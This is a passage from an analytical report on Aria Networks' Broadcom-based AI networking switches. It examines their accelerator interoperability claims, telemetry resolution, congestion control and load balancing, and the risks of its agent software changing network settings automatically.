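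Aria aims to update its software weekly, while established vendors usually do so once or twice a year, according to Network World. Frequent releases can deliver fixes sooner, but Aria must test each one thoroughly for the software to count as "hardened." A buyer would need to know what those tests cover and how quickly Aria can reverse a faulty update.

### What Aria designed and what others can buy

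Broadcom's chips provide the lanes, port counts, packet buffer and hardware for moving traffic off failed links described in this section. Other companies can buy the same chips and run SONiC on them. *DriveNets Intros New High-Speed AI Switches* (Jander, 2026) reports that DriveNets introduced liquid-cooled and air-cooled Tomahawk 6 switches in July 2026. Arista's *7060XE7 Series* includes models with 64 ports of 1.6 terabits and 128 ports of 800 gigabits.

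On its website, Aria Networks calls its switches "engineered from the ASIC up". An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular purpose. Broadcom, not Aria, designed the one in these switches, the Tomahawk. Karam said in *Apstra founder launches Aria to tackle AI networking performance* that detailed telemetry already exists in Broadcom's chips and that the difficulty is extracting and using it.

Aria's contribution at the chip level is software. Karam told Network World that Aria's code runs on ARM processors inside the switch chip and collects telemetry there. Broadcom built six such processors into the Tomahawk 5 so that its customers could write programs of this kind. A competitor with the same chip could write similar software, but would have to do the engineering itself.

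Aria also chooses the switch's circuit boards, power supplies and cooling, though it doesn't say in its press release whether it designed them or bought them from a contract manufacturer. If a customer replaced an Aria switch with another Tomahawk 6 model with the same layout, the network could keep its size and port speeds but would lose the telemetry that Aria's code collects on that switch.

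## Can one network serve any AI chip?

Aria's switches can carry traffic for any accelerator that has a standard Ethernet connection. But each chip maker has its own links inside a server or pod, its own communication software and often its own network cards, and Aria's switches don't make those interchangeable. A buyer who changes chips can therefore keep much, but not all, of the network.

Aria claimed more broadly in its April press release that its product lets operators be "accelerator agnostic", with "no vendor lock-in". Babu said operators could upgrade or switch hardware without overhauling the entire network. Converge Digest reports that Aria says Nvidia GPUs, AMD accelerators, Google TPUs and custom chips can all work within a common network, and that Aria's case for interoperability includes scale-up networks.

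### What the chips share

All servers on an Ethernet network use compatible cables and ports, the same format for packaging data and the same Internet Protocol (IP) addressing. RoCE runs on top of these layers, mostly in the network cards, and communication libraries such as NCCL run above RoCE.

A switch works mainly with the lower layers. It forwards packets from AMD and Nvidia servers in the same way, because the address doesn't depend on who made the accelerator. Aria's claim holds at this level, but it would also hold for Arista's switches or any other standard Ethernet switch that supports RoCE. Large operators already work this way. Meta (2025), for example, described a RoCE network that serves accelerators and network cards from several makers.

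A training job normally runs on one maker's chips, even when different makers' chips share a network, because their communication software doesn't ordinarily work together. Nvidia has NCCL, AMD has RCCL, and on TPUs Google's XLA compiler plans the collective operations. A "common" network therefore means that an Nvidia cluster and an AMD cluster can use the same switches for separate jobs, which is useful to a company that rents out several kinds of accelerator.

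### The links inside a server or pod

Scale-up links are the least interchangeable part of the network. An Arista deployment guide says that GPUs within a server communicate through their native interfaces, such as Nvidia's NVLink or AMD's Infinity Fabric. An NVLink port doesn't use Ethernet, so it can't connect to an Aria switch. A buyer who replaces Nvidia servers also gives up NVLink and any NVLink switches in the rack.

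Google's TPUs depart further from the usual design. Each TPU connects directly to its neighbors through Google's inter-chip interconnect, and in the larger TPU models the chips form a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are joined. Optical circuit switches, which redirect light without reading packets, connect blocks of the grid. A pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs, announced in 2025, can hold 9,216 chips. The 512 accelerators in the earlier example would fit in a small part of one pod, and their whole gradient exchange could stay on Google's links. An Ethernet network would still load data, save checkpoints and connect pods, but it would affect training speed far less.

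Most TPU customers also can't choose their network, because Google has mostly rented out TPUs through its own cloud, where it runs the network itself. Aria's support for TPUs matters only to customers that can put them in a data center where they control the network.

### Ethernet for scale-up

Chip makers and operators are trying to bring Ethernet into the scale-up network, which could eventually make Aria's broader claim more realistic. Meta has gone furthest with its own accelerator, the MTIA 300, which it uses to train recommendation models. InfoQ (2026) reports that the chip's package contains twelve 800-gigabit network cards. Meta uses the same cards for both networks, with up to 1 terabyte per second inside a rack and 200 gigabytes per second between racks (Meta, 2026). It can change that split by reconfiguring the network, without changing the hardware.

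Ordinary Ethernet needs some additions to work in a scale-up network, where accelerators read and write each other's memory directly and even a short delay can leave a chip waiting. A Broadcom (2026) presentation describes two. With link-level retry, the device at one end of a cable immediately reports a missing packet and the device at the other end resends from that point, so the original sender doesn't have to detect the loss. With credit-based flow control, a device sends only as much data as the next device has reported room for, which keeps the next device's buffer from overflowing.

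Both methods are part of Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), an industry effort that Meta and others launched in October 2025. According to Arista, ESUN covers the physical connection, the link and the packet headers, and allows different protocols above them. Two chip makers could therefore use ESUN and the same kind of switch, yet have accelerators that can't read each other's memory.

Arista's first ESUN system, the SU-144, connects up to 144 accelerators through a single switch hop and up to 1,024 across racks, as Kerravala reported in *Arista takes Ethernet into the rack, and the network becomes the backplane* (2026). In one version, the switch cards plug directly into the servers. In another, copper cables connect them within the rack. In a third, a separate rack of switches serves several racks of accelerators. The first two depend on the mechanical design of the servers, so an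 operator couldn't simply swap in another maker's servers. SiliconANGLE describes Arista's scale-up products as "co-developed and custom-engineered", so they are far from a network that accepts any chip.

*Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia's AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) lists partners including AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm, but Nvidia and Google are also missing from this list. ESUN also competes with other open designs, including UALink, which has its own four-layer protocol (APNIC, 2025).

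Karam told Pulse 2.0 that Aria has expanded from scale-out to scale-up and other networks. This is plausible, since Meta plans to use switch chips with the same capacity as the Tomahawk 6 for its next scale-up design. But Karam didn't name an accelerator that uses Aria's switches for scale-up, and Nvidia GPUs with NVLink and TPUs with Google's interconnect couldn't use them for that.

### How Nvidia pairs its switches with its cards

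On the scale-out network, the network card limits a buyer's choices more than the accelerator does. For example, Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet product for AI clusters, divides several jobs between Nvidia's switches and its network cards, called SuperNICs.

The first job is spreading traffic. A Spectrum switch sends the packets of a single transfer over many routes, which avoids the collisions that occur when each transfer has a fixed route. But packets that take different routes can arrive out of order, and a conventional RoCE card may treat the gap as a loss and request the data again. Nvidia's cards use direct data placement, which the company lists among the main features of Spectrum-X. The card writes each packet directly to its correct place in memory, so packets can arrive in any order. Blocks and Files' *Nvidia says Spectrum-X adaptive routing can boost storage fabric bandwidth* describes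 the same division of work between switch and card for storage traffic.

The switch and the card also work together to manage congestion. A switch can mark packets to warn senders that a queue is growing. According to NVIDIA, a Spectrum switch does this only after it has run out of less busy routes and the queue is still growing. The cards combine these marks with their own measurements of round-trip time and slow down. A short burst that the switch can spread over other routes doesn't slow the senders.

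The meaning of a mark therefore depends on the switch. On a switch with conventional settings, a mark can simply mean that a queue has passed a certain length, perhaps for a few microseconds. If a card treats every mark as a sign that no other route is free, it may slow down more than necessary. The two devices would still exchange data correctly, but more slowly.

Nvidia says that Spectrum-X improved network performance 1.6-fold on its Israel-1 supercomputer. Nvidia sells both halves of the pair, so it benefits from a large figure, and a gain in network performance may not speed up training by the same amount. In the earlier cluster of 512 accelerators, a gradient exchange at full link speed added 0.63 seconds to 3 seconds of computation. If a poorer pairing made the exchange take 1.6 times as long, it would last about 1 second, and the cluster would produce about 9 percent less. The slower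 exchange would not reduce output if it ran entirely during the computation.

A cluster with Nvidia's cards and Aria's switches wouldn't necessarily lose that much. The Tomahawk chips have their own load balancing, which Aria's software adjusts. But the operator gives up a combination that one company designed and tested together. Aria's engineers presumably have to find out which of the card's features work with the switch and choose settings for them.

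Other companies also split the work between card and switch. When Arista pairs its switches with Broadcom's cards, the card can respond to congestion by changing a number in the packet header, which makes the switch calculate a different route. Two of SONiC's newer features for AI also depend on the card, as Lu and Mahajan explain in *How SONiC Powers the World's Largest AI Infrastructure* (2026). In the first, the card writes the full route into each packet's address. In the second, called packet trimming, a switch with a full buffer cuts a packet down to its header and rushes the header to its destination. The receiving card then requests the missing data right away, which it can do only if it recognizes trimmed packets.

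Buyers can't always choose the network card separately. In Nvidia's GB300 systems, the 800-gigabit ConnectX-8 card also contains the PCIe switch, which connects the GPU to other devices in the server. At Hot Chips (2025), Nvidia described the ConnectX-8 as the chip "that connects the GPU to the outside world". Replacing it with AMD's card would mean redesigning the server.

### Ultra Ethernet and AMD's card

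Ultra Ethernet is meant to provide the benefits of such pairings with equipment from different makers. Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet* lists AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta and Microsoft among the consortium's founding members. Version 1.0 of the standard, released in June 2025, includes a new transport protocol for network cards, with modern congestion control and its own form of RDMA. SemiAnalysis notes that operators can use it with existing Ethernet switches, which makes the cards the more important purchase.

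The standard also covers software through libfabric, an open programming interface that already works with many kinds of network. Collective libraries can connect to libfabric through plugins, according to Manuals.plus' *Demystifying Ultra Ethernet*. If every card maker supports the interface well, a library will need fewer changes to work with a different card, though the libraries would remain separate.

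Ultra Ethernet 1.1 came out on October 12, 2026. Its additions include a profile for scale-up networks, collective operations inside switches, and a packet tag that carries congestion measurements from the busiest switch back to the sender, as Kerner reported in *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (2026). Operators will also be able to program their own congestion control. That should make network cards more adaptable, but two cards that meet the standard could behave quite differently.

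Buyers have little independent evidence that products from different makers work well together. BTW Media reports that makers mostly vouch for their own compliance, and that there is no comprehensive public register of independent certifications. A draft from the internet standards body IETF (2026) proposes reproducible tests that would compare switch chips and network cards under AI workloads, using both RoCE and Ultra Ethernet. Such tests could show how much performance a buyer loses by mixing makers.

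AMD's Pollara 400, the only network card named in Aria's press release, has a programmable transport. Meta used this programmability when it developed MetaRoCE, a protocol that sends a transfer over several routes at once. According to AMD's *MetaRoCE*, engineers first implemented the protocol on the Pollara 400 and later deployed it on the faster Vulcano 800. An operator with such a card might be able to adopt a new protocol by changing the software rather than replacing the card.

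AMD's endorsement of Aria is the best public evidence that Aria's switches work with a card not made by Nvidia, though it includes no performance figures. An example of a customer moving an Aria network from one maker's accelerators to another's would be stronger evidence, but Aria hasn't published one.

### A replacement, part by part

Suppose an operator has the cluster of 512 Nvidia GPUs from the earlier example, in 64 servers, with a 400-gigabit card for each GPU. Six of Aria's High Radix switches connect the servers, four as leaves and two as spines. After a few years, the operator wants to replace the servers with 64 AMD servers, each with eight GPUs and eight Pollara 400 cards, or with TPUs.

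| Part | Change to AMD | Change to TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and spine links | Stay | Can stay, but carry much less training traffic |
| Addresses and routing | Stay, with new entries for the servers | Stay, with new entries for the servers |
| Cables to the servers | Stay if speed, lanes and fiber type match | Depends on the TPU servers' cards |
| Load balancing and congestion settings | Retune for the new cards | Retune for the new cards and lighter traffic |
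| Network cards | Replace | Replace with the servers |
| Scale-up links | Replace NVLink with AMD's links | Replace NVLink with Google's interconnect |
| Collective operations | Move from NCCL to RCCL | Move to Google's XLA compiler |

The AMD case is the favorable one for Aria. The new cards have the same speed as the old ones, so the operator needs the same number of switch ports. The switches can also keep their transceivers if those on the new cards use matching optical signals. Most of the network work is then testing and tuning. Moving the models' code off Nvidia's software, which switches can't help with, is probably a bigger job.

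A change in port speed makes the replacement more expensive. If the new AMD servers have 800-gigabit Vulcano cards, full bandwidth requires eight leaves and four spines, twice as many switches as before. The operator can keep the original six but has to buy six more, rearrange the links between the switches, and replace the transceivers at the servers' end. If the new cards use 200-gigabit lanes, they will also need a gearbox to work with the High Radix model's 100-gigabit lanes.

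The operator could instead run the new cards at 400 gigabits and keep all six switches. The gradient exchange would still take 0.63 seconds, but the faster accelerators would finish computing sooner. If computation fell from 3 seconds to 1.5 and none of the exchange overlapped with it, the exchange would take up 30 percent of each update's time, up from 17 percent. Upgrading to newer Nvidia GPUs with faster cards would cause the same problem, so it has nothing to do with openness. An operator may have to overhaul a network to make it faster even when every part is compatible.

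### When the freedom is worth money

Keeping the switches when the accelerators are replaced saves money only if the switches have useful years left. Large cloud companies expect both to last about equally long. In 2023, Alphabet set the useful life of its servers and certain network equipment at six years, and in 2025 Meta set 5.5 years for most of its servers and network equipment. These are accounting estimates, and companies may remove machines earlier or later. The calculator on Aria Networks' website uses a similar period, covering the cost of a network over five years.

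New accelerators appear much more often than new generations of switch chips. Nvidia releases them about once a year, and Techzine reports that Meta releases its own about every six months. Broadcom announced the Tomahawk 6 switch chip almost three years after the Tomahawk 5. An operator will therefore see several generations of accelerator during the life of one switch. Operators are more likely to add new chips beside the old ones than to remove working machines, so being able to mix makers in one building may be worth more than being able to replace one maker with another.

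Keeping the network could save money when an operator replaces its accelerators early. Aria says the network accounts for 10 to 15 percent of a cluster's cost. At 12.5 percent, the network in a $100 million cluster would cost $12.5 million. If the operator replaces every accelerator after three years and can't reuse a network that would have lasted five, it wastes two-fifths of the network's price, or $5 million. Keeping the network would save roughly that amount at most, minus the cost of retuning and new transceivers. If the operator replaces everything after five years, a reusable network saves nothing.

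A buyer may gain more from threatening to leave a supplier than from leaving. If the servers in the same cluster cost $80 million, a discount of about 6 percent on them is also worth $5 million. But an accelerator maker will take the threat seriously only if the buyer's software, as well as its network, can work with another maker's chips.

Operators that rent out several makers' chips, or expect to buy whichever chips are in stock, have the most to gain from a network that works with any chip. An operator that is certain to stay with Nvidia has little use for that flexibility and should compare it with what Spectrum-X offers. If the cluster's output is worth at least what the cluster cost, losing 5 percent of it because the network and chips work less well together would cancel the $5 million saving.

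### The switch chip

Karam told Pulse 2.0 that Aria is open across accelerators, network cards, workload schedulers, storage systems and models. Switch chips aren't on that list, and a shortage or a price increase at Broadcom would affect every Aria customer, whatever accelerators they use. Broadcom also helps Google design its TPUs, so an Aria customer that moved from Nvidia to TPUs would depend more on Broadcom.

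SONiC reduces this dependence somewhat because its SAI commands also work with chips from other makers, including Nvidia. Dell sells Nvidia's Spectrum-X hardware with Dell's own version of SONiC, according to the company's *Open Ethernet for AI*. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes a Meta switch with two variants, one using a Tomahawk 6 chip and the other Nvidia's Spectrum-6. Both run Meta's own operating system, which also uses SAI.

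Meta has the engineers to maintain that software and buys enough to justify two designs. An Aria customer can't put a different chip in a switch it already owns, but it could buy SONiC switches with another maker's chip and reuse much of its routing configuration and its staff's knowledge.

Aria itself would have a harder time changing suppliers. The most distinctive part of its product is the telemetry code inside the Broadcom chip. SAI doesn't help with that code, so Aria would have to rewrite it for a chip with different processors and counters.

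## How does the software detect and correct network faults?

The process starts with Aria's telemetry code in the switch chip and ends with a message to the operator. For example, suppose a transceiver is failing on a cable between a leaf and a spine in the earlier cluster of 512 accelerators. At 800 gigabits per second, every link gets some bits wrong, and the receiving port repairs them with an error-correcting code. As the transceiver deteriorates, the port makes more repairs, until some packets contain more errors than the code can fix and the port discards them.

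The sending network card then resends each lost packet and everything that followed it. At 400 gigabits per second, with a round trip of 10 microseconds, the card has sent about 500 kilobytes more by the time it detects the loss, so losing one 4-kilobyte packet means resending about 120 packets. Two accelerators wait for the data, which delays the rest of their ring and then the whole job. The operator may notice only that training has slowed.

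Aria designed its software to find a failing transceiver, steer traffic away from it and tell someone to replace it. In theCUBE's interview *Mansour Karam, Aria Networks* (2026), Karam said that optics fail in "a very specific pattern", which can give the software seconds or even many minutes of warning.

### Why sampling speed matters

Detecting congestion requires faster measurement than detecting a slow rise in errors, because congestion can come and go between two readings. An 800-gigabit port carries 100 gigabytes per second, so a 200-microsecond burst at full speed carries 20 megabytes. If the port is otherwise idle, a tool that reads its byte counter once a second records an average load of 0.02 percent. Engineers call such short surges microbursts.

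If two machines each send at 800 gigabits per second toward that port for 200 microseconds, half of the data has to wait. The 20 megabytes in the queue fit in a 165-megabyte buffer, so the switch discards nothing and its count of lost packets stays at zero, but the last packet in the queue arrives 200 microseconds late.

Kentik, which sells network monitoring, says conventional polling every one or five minutes averages such bursts "into background noise". Karam told theCUBE that typical tools take a reading every second or every 30 seconds. He considers this rate adequate for checking whether a network is configured correctly, but too slow for improving its performance.

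A single delay of 200 microseconds hardly matters in a gradient exchange lasting 0.63 seconds, but if it recurs at each of the 126 steps of a 64-accelerator ring, it adds 25 milliseconds, or about 0.7 percent of an update that takes 3.63 seconds. It could plausibly recur because training repeats the same exchange at every update, and AMD describes "harmonic-like patterns" in the congestion of training clusters. Delays can slow inference more. A mixture-of-experts model with 60 expert layers exchanges data twice per layer, so a 200-microsecond delay in every exchange would add 24 milliseconds to each token.

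Shorter delays disrupted training far more in a test described in Juniper Networks' *The Hidden Cost of Jitter in AI/ML Training Fabrics* (2025). Engineers used a Linux tool to add jitter, or varying delay, to selected routes and timed 100 training iterations. The run took 12 minutes without added jitter, 18.4 minutes with 20 microseconds and 31.1 minutes with 50 microseconds. Training stalled at 100 microseconds.

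Waiting alone probably doesn't explain those results. With 20 microseconds of jitter, each iteration took 3.8 seconds longer, which would require about 190,000 such delays one after another. The varying delays may also have put packets out of order, causing the network cards to resend data. The test is good evidence that small timing differences can seriously harm training, but it doesn't show how much each microsecond of jitter would slow other clusters. Juniper also sells products meant to prevent the problem.

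### What "100 to 10,000 times finer" means

In its April press release, Aria Networks claimed that its telemetry has 100 to 10,000 times finer resolution than "traditional tools". CRN gave the range as 10 to 10,000. Neither version includes the interval the traditional tools use, which is needed to interpret the claim. The table uses one-second polling, the faster of Karam's two examples, and the same 200-microsecond burst on an otherwise idle port.

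| Improvement over one-second polling | Sampling interval | Highest load recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 second | 0.02% |
| 10 times | 100 milliseconds | 0.2% |
| 100 times | 10 milliseconds | 2% |
| 10,000 times | 100 microseconds | 100% |

The burst is clearly visible only at the top of Aria's range. If the baseline is 30 seconds instead, a 10,000-fold improvement gives a 3-millisecond interval, and the burst appears as a load of less than 7 percent.

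Aria also says its telemetry has microsecond resolution. One reading per microsecond would be a million times finer than one per second, so the two claims don't match if the baseline is one second, but they would if it is 10 milliseconds. Aria may also be using "microsecond" loosely to mean tens or hundreds of microseconds. The wide range could partly reflect different rates for different measurements, since a transceiver's temperature changes much more slowly than the length of a queue.

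The version on Aria Networks' website, "100 to 10,000x the resolution of competitors", is harder to defend. Arista's AI Analyzer already records traffic at 100-microsecond intervals, according to Tech Field Day, which hosts vendors' technical presentations. A 10,000-fold improvement on that would be one reading every 10 nanoseconds, but an 800-gigabit port takes about 41 nanoseconds just to send a 4-kilobyte packet. The claim can be true only of competitors with much slower tools.

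NVIDIA also calls high-frequency telemetry essential for finding packet loss and microsecond delays in RDMA networks. The harder problem is the amount of data. Reading one 8-byte counter on each of a switch's 128 ports every microsecond produces about 1 gigabyte per second, or 88 terabytes a day, and a switch has many counters per port. Sending all of that to a central computer would be wasteful, so it makes sense to run code inside the chip that monitors the counters and sends only summaries and unusual events.

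Researchers showed years ago that this kind of filtering works. *BurstRadar* (2018) describes a prototype that ran on a programmable switch chip and recorded information only about packets involved in microbursts. In tests with traffic modeled on Facebook's network, it needed a tenth of the data collection and processing of existing methods. By 2021 the chip maker Marvell was promoting its own approach to telemetry in switch chips (Mizrahi, Vovnoboy et al., *Network Telemetry Solutions for Data Center and Enterprise Networks*, 2021). If Aria is doing something new, it is therefore more likely to be in how it uses the measurements than in collecting them.

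### From measurements to a diagnosis

An operator can see from a long queue where packets waited, but not why. Karam told Pulse 2.0 that Aria has built a "context layer" that puts the behavior of switches, optics, network cards, servers, accelerators and jobs on one timeline. The inputs include firmware details and metrics from customers' machine learning tools, according to Aria's website.

Combining these sources helps because different faults can slow a job in the same way while leaving different traces elsewhere:

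| Cause | At the switch | At the network card | In the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing transceiver | More errors on one port | Resent data on transfers using that link | Accelerators using the link finish late |
| Uneven traffic | A long queue on one link while similar links have room | Congestion notices, but no errors | Delays change when routes change |
| Too many senders to one receiver | A queue at the receiver's port | Congestion notices at many senders | Delays recur at the same point in each update |
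| Slow accelerator | No queue, but some traffic starts late | No errors or congestion notices | One accelerator computes for longer |

In the transceiver example, the software would find rising errors on one leaf port, resent data at the cards whose transfers cross that port, and late finishes in the affected rings. If the errors began before the job slowed, the transceiver is the most likely cause, since neither a slow accelerator nor congestion would explain the errors.

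The switch's clock and the server's clock must match to within a few microseconds for the software to tell which of two events 20 microseconds apart came first. Neither Aria's press release nor Karam's interviews explain how the company synchronizes clocks across equipment from different makers.

Karam told Pulse 2.0 about a demonstration in which someone asked the system, "Why is my training job slow?" The system combined data from the network, the GPUs and the job software, found a congestion event lasting 200 microseconds and guided the operator toward a fix. One such event couldn't noticeably slow a training job, as calculated earlier, so it must have recurred or triggered something worse, such as data having to be sent again. The demonstration took place at Aria's launch event, and Aria presumably chose the fault. A stronger test would have an outsider introduce faults without telling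 Aria which ones, and would measure how many the software diagnosed correctly and how often it flagged healthy parts as faulty.

### Spreading traffic across links

Aria says its platform automatically adjusts routing, load balancing, congestion management and failover. Network World names two of the mechanisms, dynamic load balancing and DCQCN. Both techniques were established before Aria was founded, so the company's contribution is choosing their settings.

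Load balancing addresses the collisions that a leaf's fixed calculation can cause. That calculation, called equal-cost multipath routing (ECMP), uses a hash function to turn some of the fields in a packet's header into a seemingly random number, then uses that number to pick one of several equally good links.

ECMP works well with thousands of small transfers. If 8,000 of them share eight links, each link gets about 1,000, typically give or take 3 percent. With eight large transfers on eight links, the chance that each gets its own link is

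8!/8⁸ = 0.24%

On average, between two and three of the eight links carry nothing, while others carry two or more transfers. AI traffic can be spread even less evenly than in this random case, because its large transfers often have very similar headers. Juniper Networks warns that this makes the hash function more likely to put several transfers on one link.

Dynamic load balancing chooses links based on current network conditions. *Dynamic Load Balancing*, a product page from the switch software maker IP Infusion, describes a version that runs in Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 and 5 chips. The chip monitors the queue and load at each outgoing port. When a transfer pauses for long enough, the chip can send the next group of packets, called a flowlet, over a less busy link. This requires no changes to the network cards.

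The length of that pause is an important setting. If one route is 20 microseconds slower than another, a pause of more than 20 microseconds ensures that earlier packets arrive before the flowlet that follows them. Requiring a shorter pause gives the switch more chances to move traffic but risks putting packets out of order. RDMA cards can send long transfers almost without pauses, so requiring a long pause may leave a large transfer on a crowded link until it ends. Network World doesn't specify which load-balancing settings Aria changes, but the pause length is an obvious candidate.

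With suitable cards, the switch can instead choose a route for each packet, as Nvidia's Spectrum-X does. Either way, a leaf normally measures only its own ports, so it may keep choosing a route even when the link between the spine and the destination leaf is crowded. Techstrong TV's *Maximize AI Cluster Performance using Juniper Self-Optimizing Ethernet with Juniper Networks* (2025) describes global load balancing, in which leaves and spines exchange information about link quality so that a leaf can avoid problems farther along the route.

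### Slowing the senders

When too many machines send to one receiver, the senders have to slow down. Better routing can't help because all the routes end at the same port. Data Center Quantized Congestion Notification (DCQCN) is a widely used method for slowing senders on RoCE networks.

The switch marks some packets when a queue grows. Let q be the queue's length, K_min the length at which marking starts and K_max the length above which the switch marks every packet. Between the two thresholds, the share of packets it marks is

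p = P_max × (q − K_min)/(K_max − K_min)

where P_max is the share marked just before the queue reaches K_max. Suppose K_min is 1 megabyte, K_max is 3 megabytes and P_max is 10 percent. If two servers each send at 400 gigabits per second toward a 400-gigabit port, the queue grows by 50 gigabytes per second. It reaches 1 megabyte after 20 microseconds and 2 megabytes after 40, at which point the switch marks 5 percent of packets.

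When marked packets arrive, the receiving card sends a congestion notice to the sender, which cuts its rate R:

new R = R × (1 − α/2)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the sender's running estimate of how severe congestion has been. It rises a little with each notice and falls when none arrive for a while. If α is 0.5, a sender at 400 gigabits per second drops to 400 × 0.75 = 300. Two such senders still send 600 gigabits per second to a 400-gigabit port, so more notices follow. The second round cuts each sender to about 225 and the third to about 168. Their combined rate is then 336 gigabits per second, and the queue shrinks. Once the notices stop, each sender raises its rate in steps, each closing half the remaining gap to its rate before the latest cut, and later tries higher rates.

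If the marking thresholds are too low, senders slow down unnecessarily during short bursts that the buffer could have absorbed. If they are too high, packets wait in long queues, and the switch may signal its neighbors to pause. Juniper Networks recommends settings that trigger marking before pausing, because a pause stops traffic entirely instead of slowing it gradually.

The best settings depend on the workload. A gradient exchange can tolerate a fairly long queue if the links stay full, but a short message during inference may need a short queue. Juniper Networks used DLRM, a recommendation model, to show engineers how to test marking and pausing settings. Settings chosen for DLRM may not suit a language model on the same switches. Karam told Network World that congestion settings not tuned to the workload cause lasting underperformance, and Juniper's guidance supports the general point.

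Tuning by hand is slow because the settings interact. *PARALEON* (2024) describes an automatic, closed-loop system that monitors the network's performance and traffic patterns and searches for better DCQCN settings when conditions change. The paper identifies two difficulties that Aria must also face: keeping an up-to-date picture of the whole network and quickly finding good settings among a very large number of combinations.

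Adjusting DCQCN settings is sometimes the wrong remedy for congestion. If two transfers collide on one link while another is empty, the switch marks packets as it would if the receiver were overloaded, so the senders slow down even though the network has spare capacity. *Dart* (2020) distinguishes these cases. It avoids slowing the senders when uneven hashing caused the congestion, and falls back on DCQCN when the network is short of capacity. Aria's combined data could help its software make the same distinction, which may be a better use of fine-grained telemetry than small adjustments to the thresholds.

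Aria's switches control only part of DCQCN. The switch applies the marking thresholds, but the network card applies the rules for cutting and raising the sending rate. Aria's software can tune both only if the card's maker lets it change the card's settings, and Network World doesn't specify whether it adjusts the thresholds, the rate rules, or both.

Microsoft provides the best evidence that DCQCN works at scale. It calls the method a cornerstone of RDMA storage in its Azure cloud, where RDMA carried about 85 percent of traffic as of November 2025. Microsoft credits careful tuning for part of that success. Storage traffic is less synchronized than AI training traffic, so settings that work well in Azure may not suit a training cluster.

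### Rerouting around a bad link

When a link fails completely, the leaf divides its traffic among the remaining links. Aria's lowest-level agents react to link events within microseconds and reroute traffic between leaves and spines within milliseconds, according to Network World. An 800-gigabit link can carry 100 megabytes in one millisecond, so even a fast response may leave a lot of data to resend. But an interruption of a few milliseconds is short compared with a gradient exchange that takes 0.63 seconds.

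The transceiver in the example has only partly failed, and its link still works, so the chip's automatic response to a dead link may never start. The software has to decide whether the errors justify taking the link out of service. Each leaf in the 512-accelerator cluster has 64 links of 800 gigabits to the spines, so removing one reduces that capacity by less than 2 percent. If the other 63 share the traffic evenly, the exchange takes at most 0.64 seconds instead of 0.63. Keeping a link that runs at half its useful speed could double the exchange time, so removing it is clearly better if the diagnosis is correct.

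A link can also "flap", or repeatedly fail and recover. If the software returns it to service each time it recovers, each new failure interrupts more transfers. A sensible rule is to keep the link out of service until it has worked without errors for some time or someone has replaced the part.

In this cluster, the software can't reroute traffic between an accelerator and its leaf switch, because each accelerator has one network card with one connection. Each transceiver in the High Radix switch serves two accelerators. If a transceiver deteriorates, no network setting can restore full speed. Operators have to replace it or move the job to another server, and moving the job requires coordination with the job scheduler.

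### The agents and the people around them

Aria divides this work among several layers of software agents because some decisions must be made faster than others. The lowest layer follows fixed rules and responds very quickly. Karam compared it to the reflex that pulls a finger away from a flame. Agents in higher layers analyze larger parts of the network and decide, for example, how to place traffic across the cluster. At the top, a large language model in the cloud explains alerts and answers questions about specific jobs.

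This arrangement keeps the language model out of decisions it would be too slow to make. It also addresses a danger Karam raised with Network World, that a general-purpose model attached to an ordinary network "could hallucinate and bring down the network". He told theCUBE that Aria uses both language models and other kinds of model, but he has given few details about the models in the middle layers.

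Operators receive alerts and ask questions, and the software produces charts suited to the task rather than a fixed dashboard. For the failing transceiver, a useful alert would identify the port, show the rise in errors, list the affected jobs, and report that traffic had moved to other links. Karam told CRN that earlier products for automating network operations had failed because they stored large amounts of telemetry and left customers to interpret it.

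Other programs can get the same information through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. According to Network World, these programs include job schedulers and the routers that distribute language model requests. A scheduler could use the data to keep a new job off a server with a deteriorating transceiver, a problem that rerouting can't fix.

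Aria also says its software can be optimized for different goals in different clusters. Karam told theCUBE that an operator processing many simple requests may want the lowest cost per million tokens, while a service with complex interactive requests may want the most tokens per second for each user. A cluster short of electricity may need the most tokens per watt. The model and the accelerators also affect these measures, so the software needs data from the jobs themselves to determine whether a network change helped.

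That requirement limits how quickly the upper layers can learn. An update in the example cluster takes 3.63 seconds, so comparing two DCQCN settings over just ten updates each takes more than a minute. Microsecond telemetry on switch queues speeds up detection but doesn't shorten this comparison, because a setting's effect on training can be measured only as updates complete.

Karam told Network World that whatever Aria's embedded engineers do "ultimately gets engineered back into the products", so a problem at one customer can lead to a new automatic check for everyone. This work also gives the young company experience with real workloads that it couldn't easily reproduce in a laboratory. But adding skilled engineers is much harder than copying software. CRN reports that Aria expects its partners to be able to take over this role eventually and sell it as their own service. If the software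 improves as planned, each customer should need less of the engineers' time, so a drop in engineer hours per cluster would be good evidence that the automation works.

### The risks of automatic changes

Many network adjustments already happen without human approval. A chip that dynamically balances traffic chooses links too quickly for anyone to review, and DCQCN changes sending rates thousands of times a second. Engineers can test these mechanisms in advance because they follow fixed rules within fixed limits. Aria's software changes the settings of these mechanisms, and a bad setting can affect every job on the network at once.

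The software could mistake a faulty sensor reading for a series of failing transceivers. If it removed 16 of a leaf's 64 links to the spines, it would cut the capacity between them by a quarter and might cause the congestion it was meant to prevent. Automatic tuning can also react to the effects of its own changes. An agent might lower the marking threshold because queues are long, which slows the senders and clears the queues. The links then look underused, so the agent raises the threshold again. Waiting longer between changes helps prevent such cycles but slows the response.

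Aria describes its safeguards mostly in general terms. Karam told Pulse 2.0 that a safe system needs detailed data, specialized agents working at the right layer and speed, "proper guardrails" and transparency for the operator. He told theCUBE that he is "not a big fan" of self-driving networks and compared Aria's software to an aircraft's autopilot, which doesn't replace the pilot. According to SiliconANGLE, the software alerts a human when it detects a potential technical issue.

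These assurances seem to conflict with Aria's marketing. Aria promises continuous tuning "without manual intervention" in its press release, and its website slogan is "You ask. Agents act." The assurances and the marketing could both be accurate if the software makes small, reversible changes alone and asks before making larger ones, but Aria hasn't published a list of which changes belong in each group. Human approval isn't unusual in this field. Aviz Networks uses a hierarchy of agents to diagnose faults and has a person validate their work for safety, according to Tech Field Day's *Operating Autonomous Agentic AI Networks with Aviz*.

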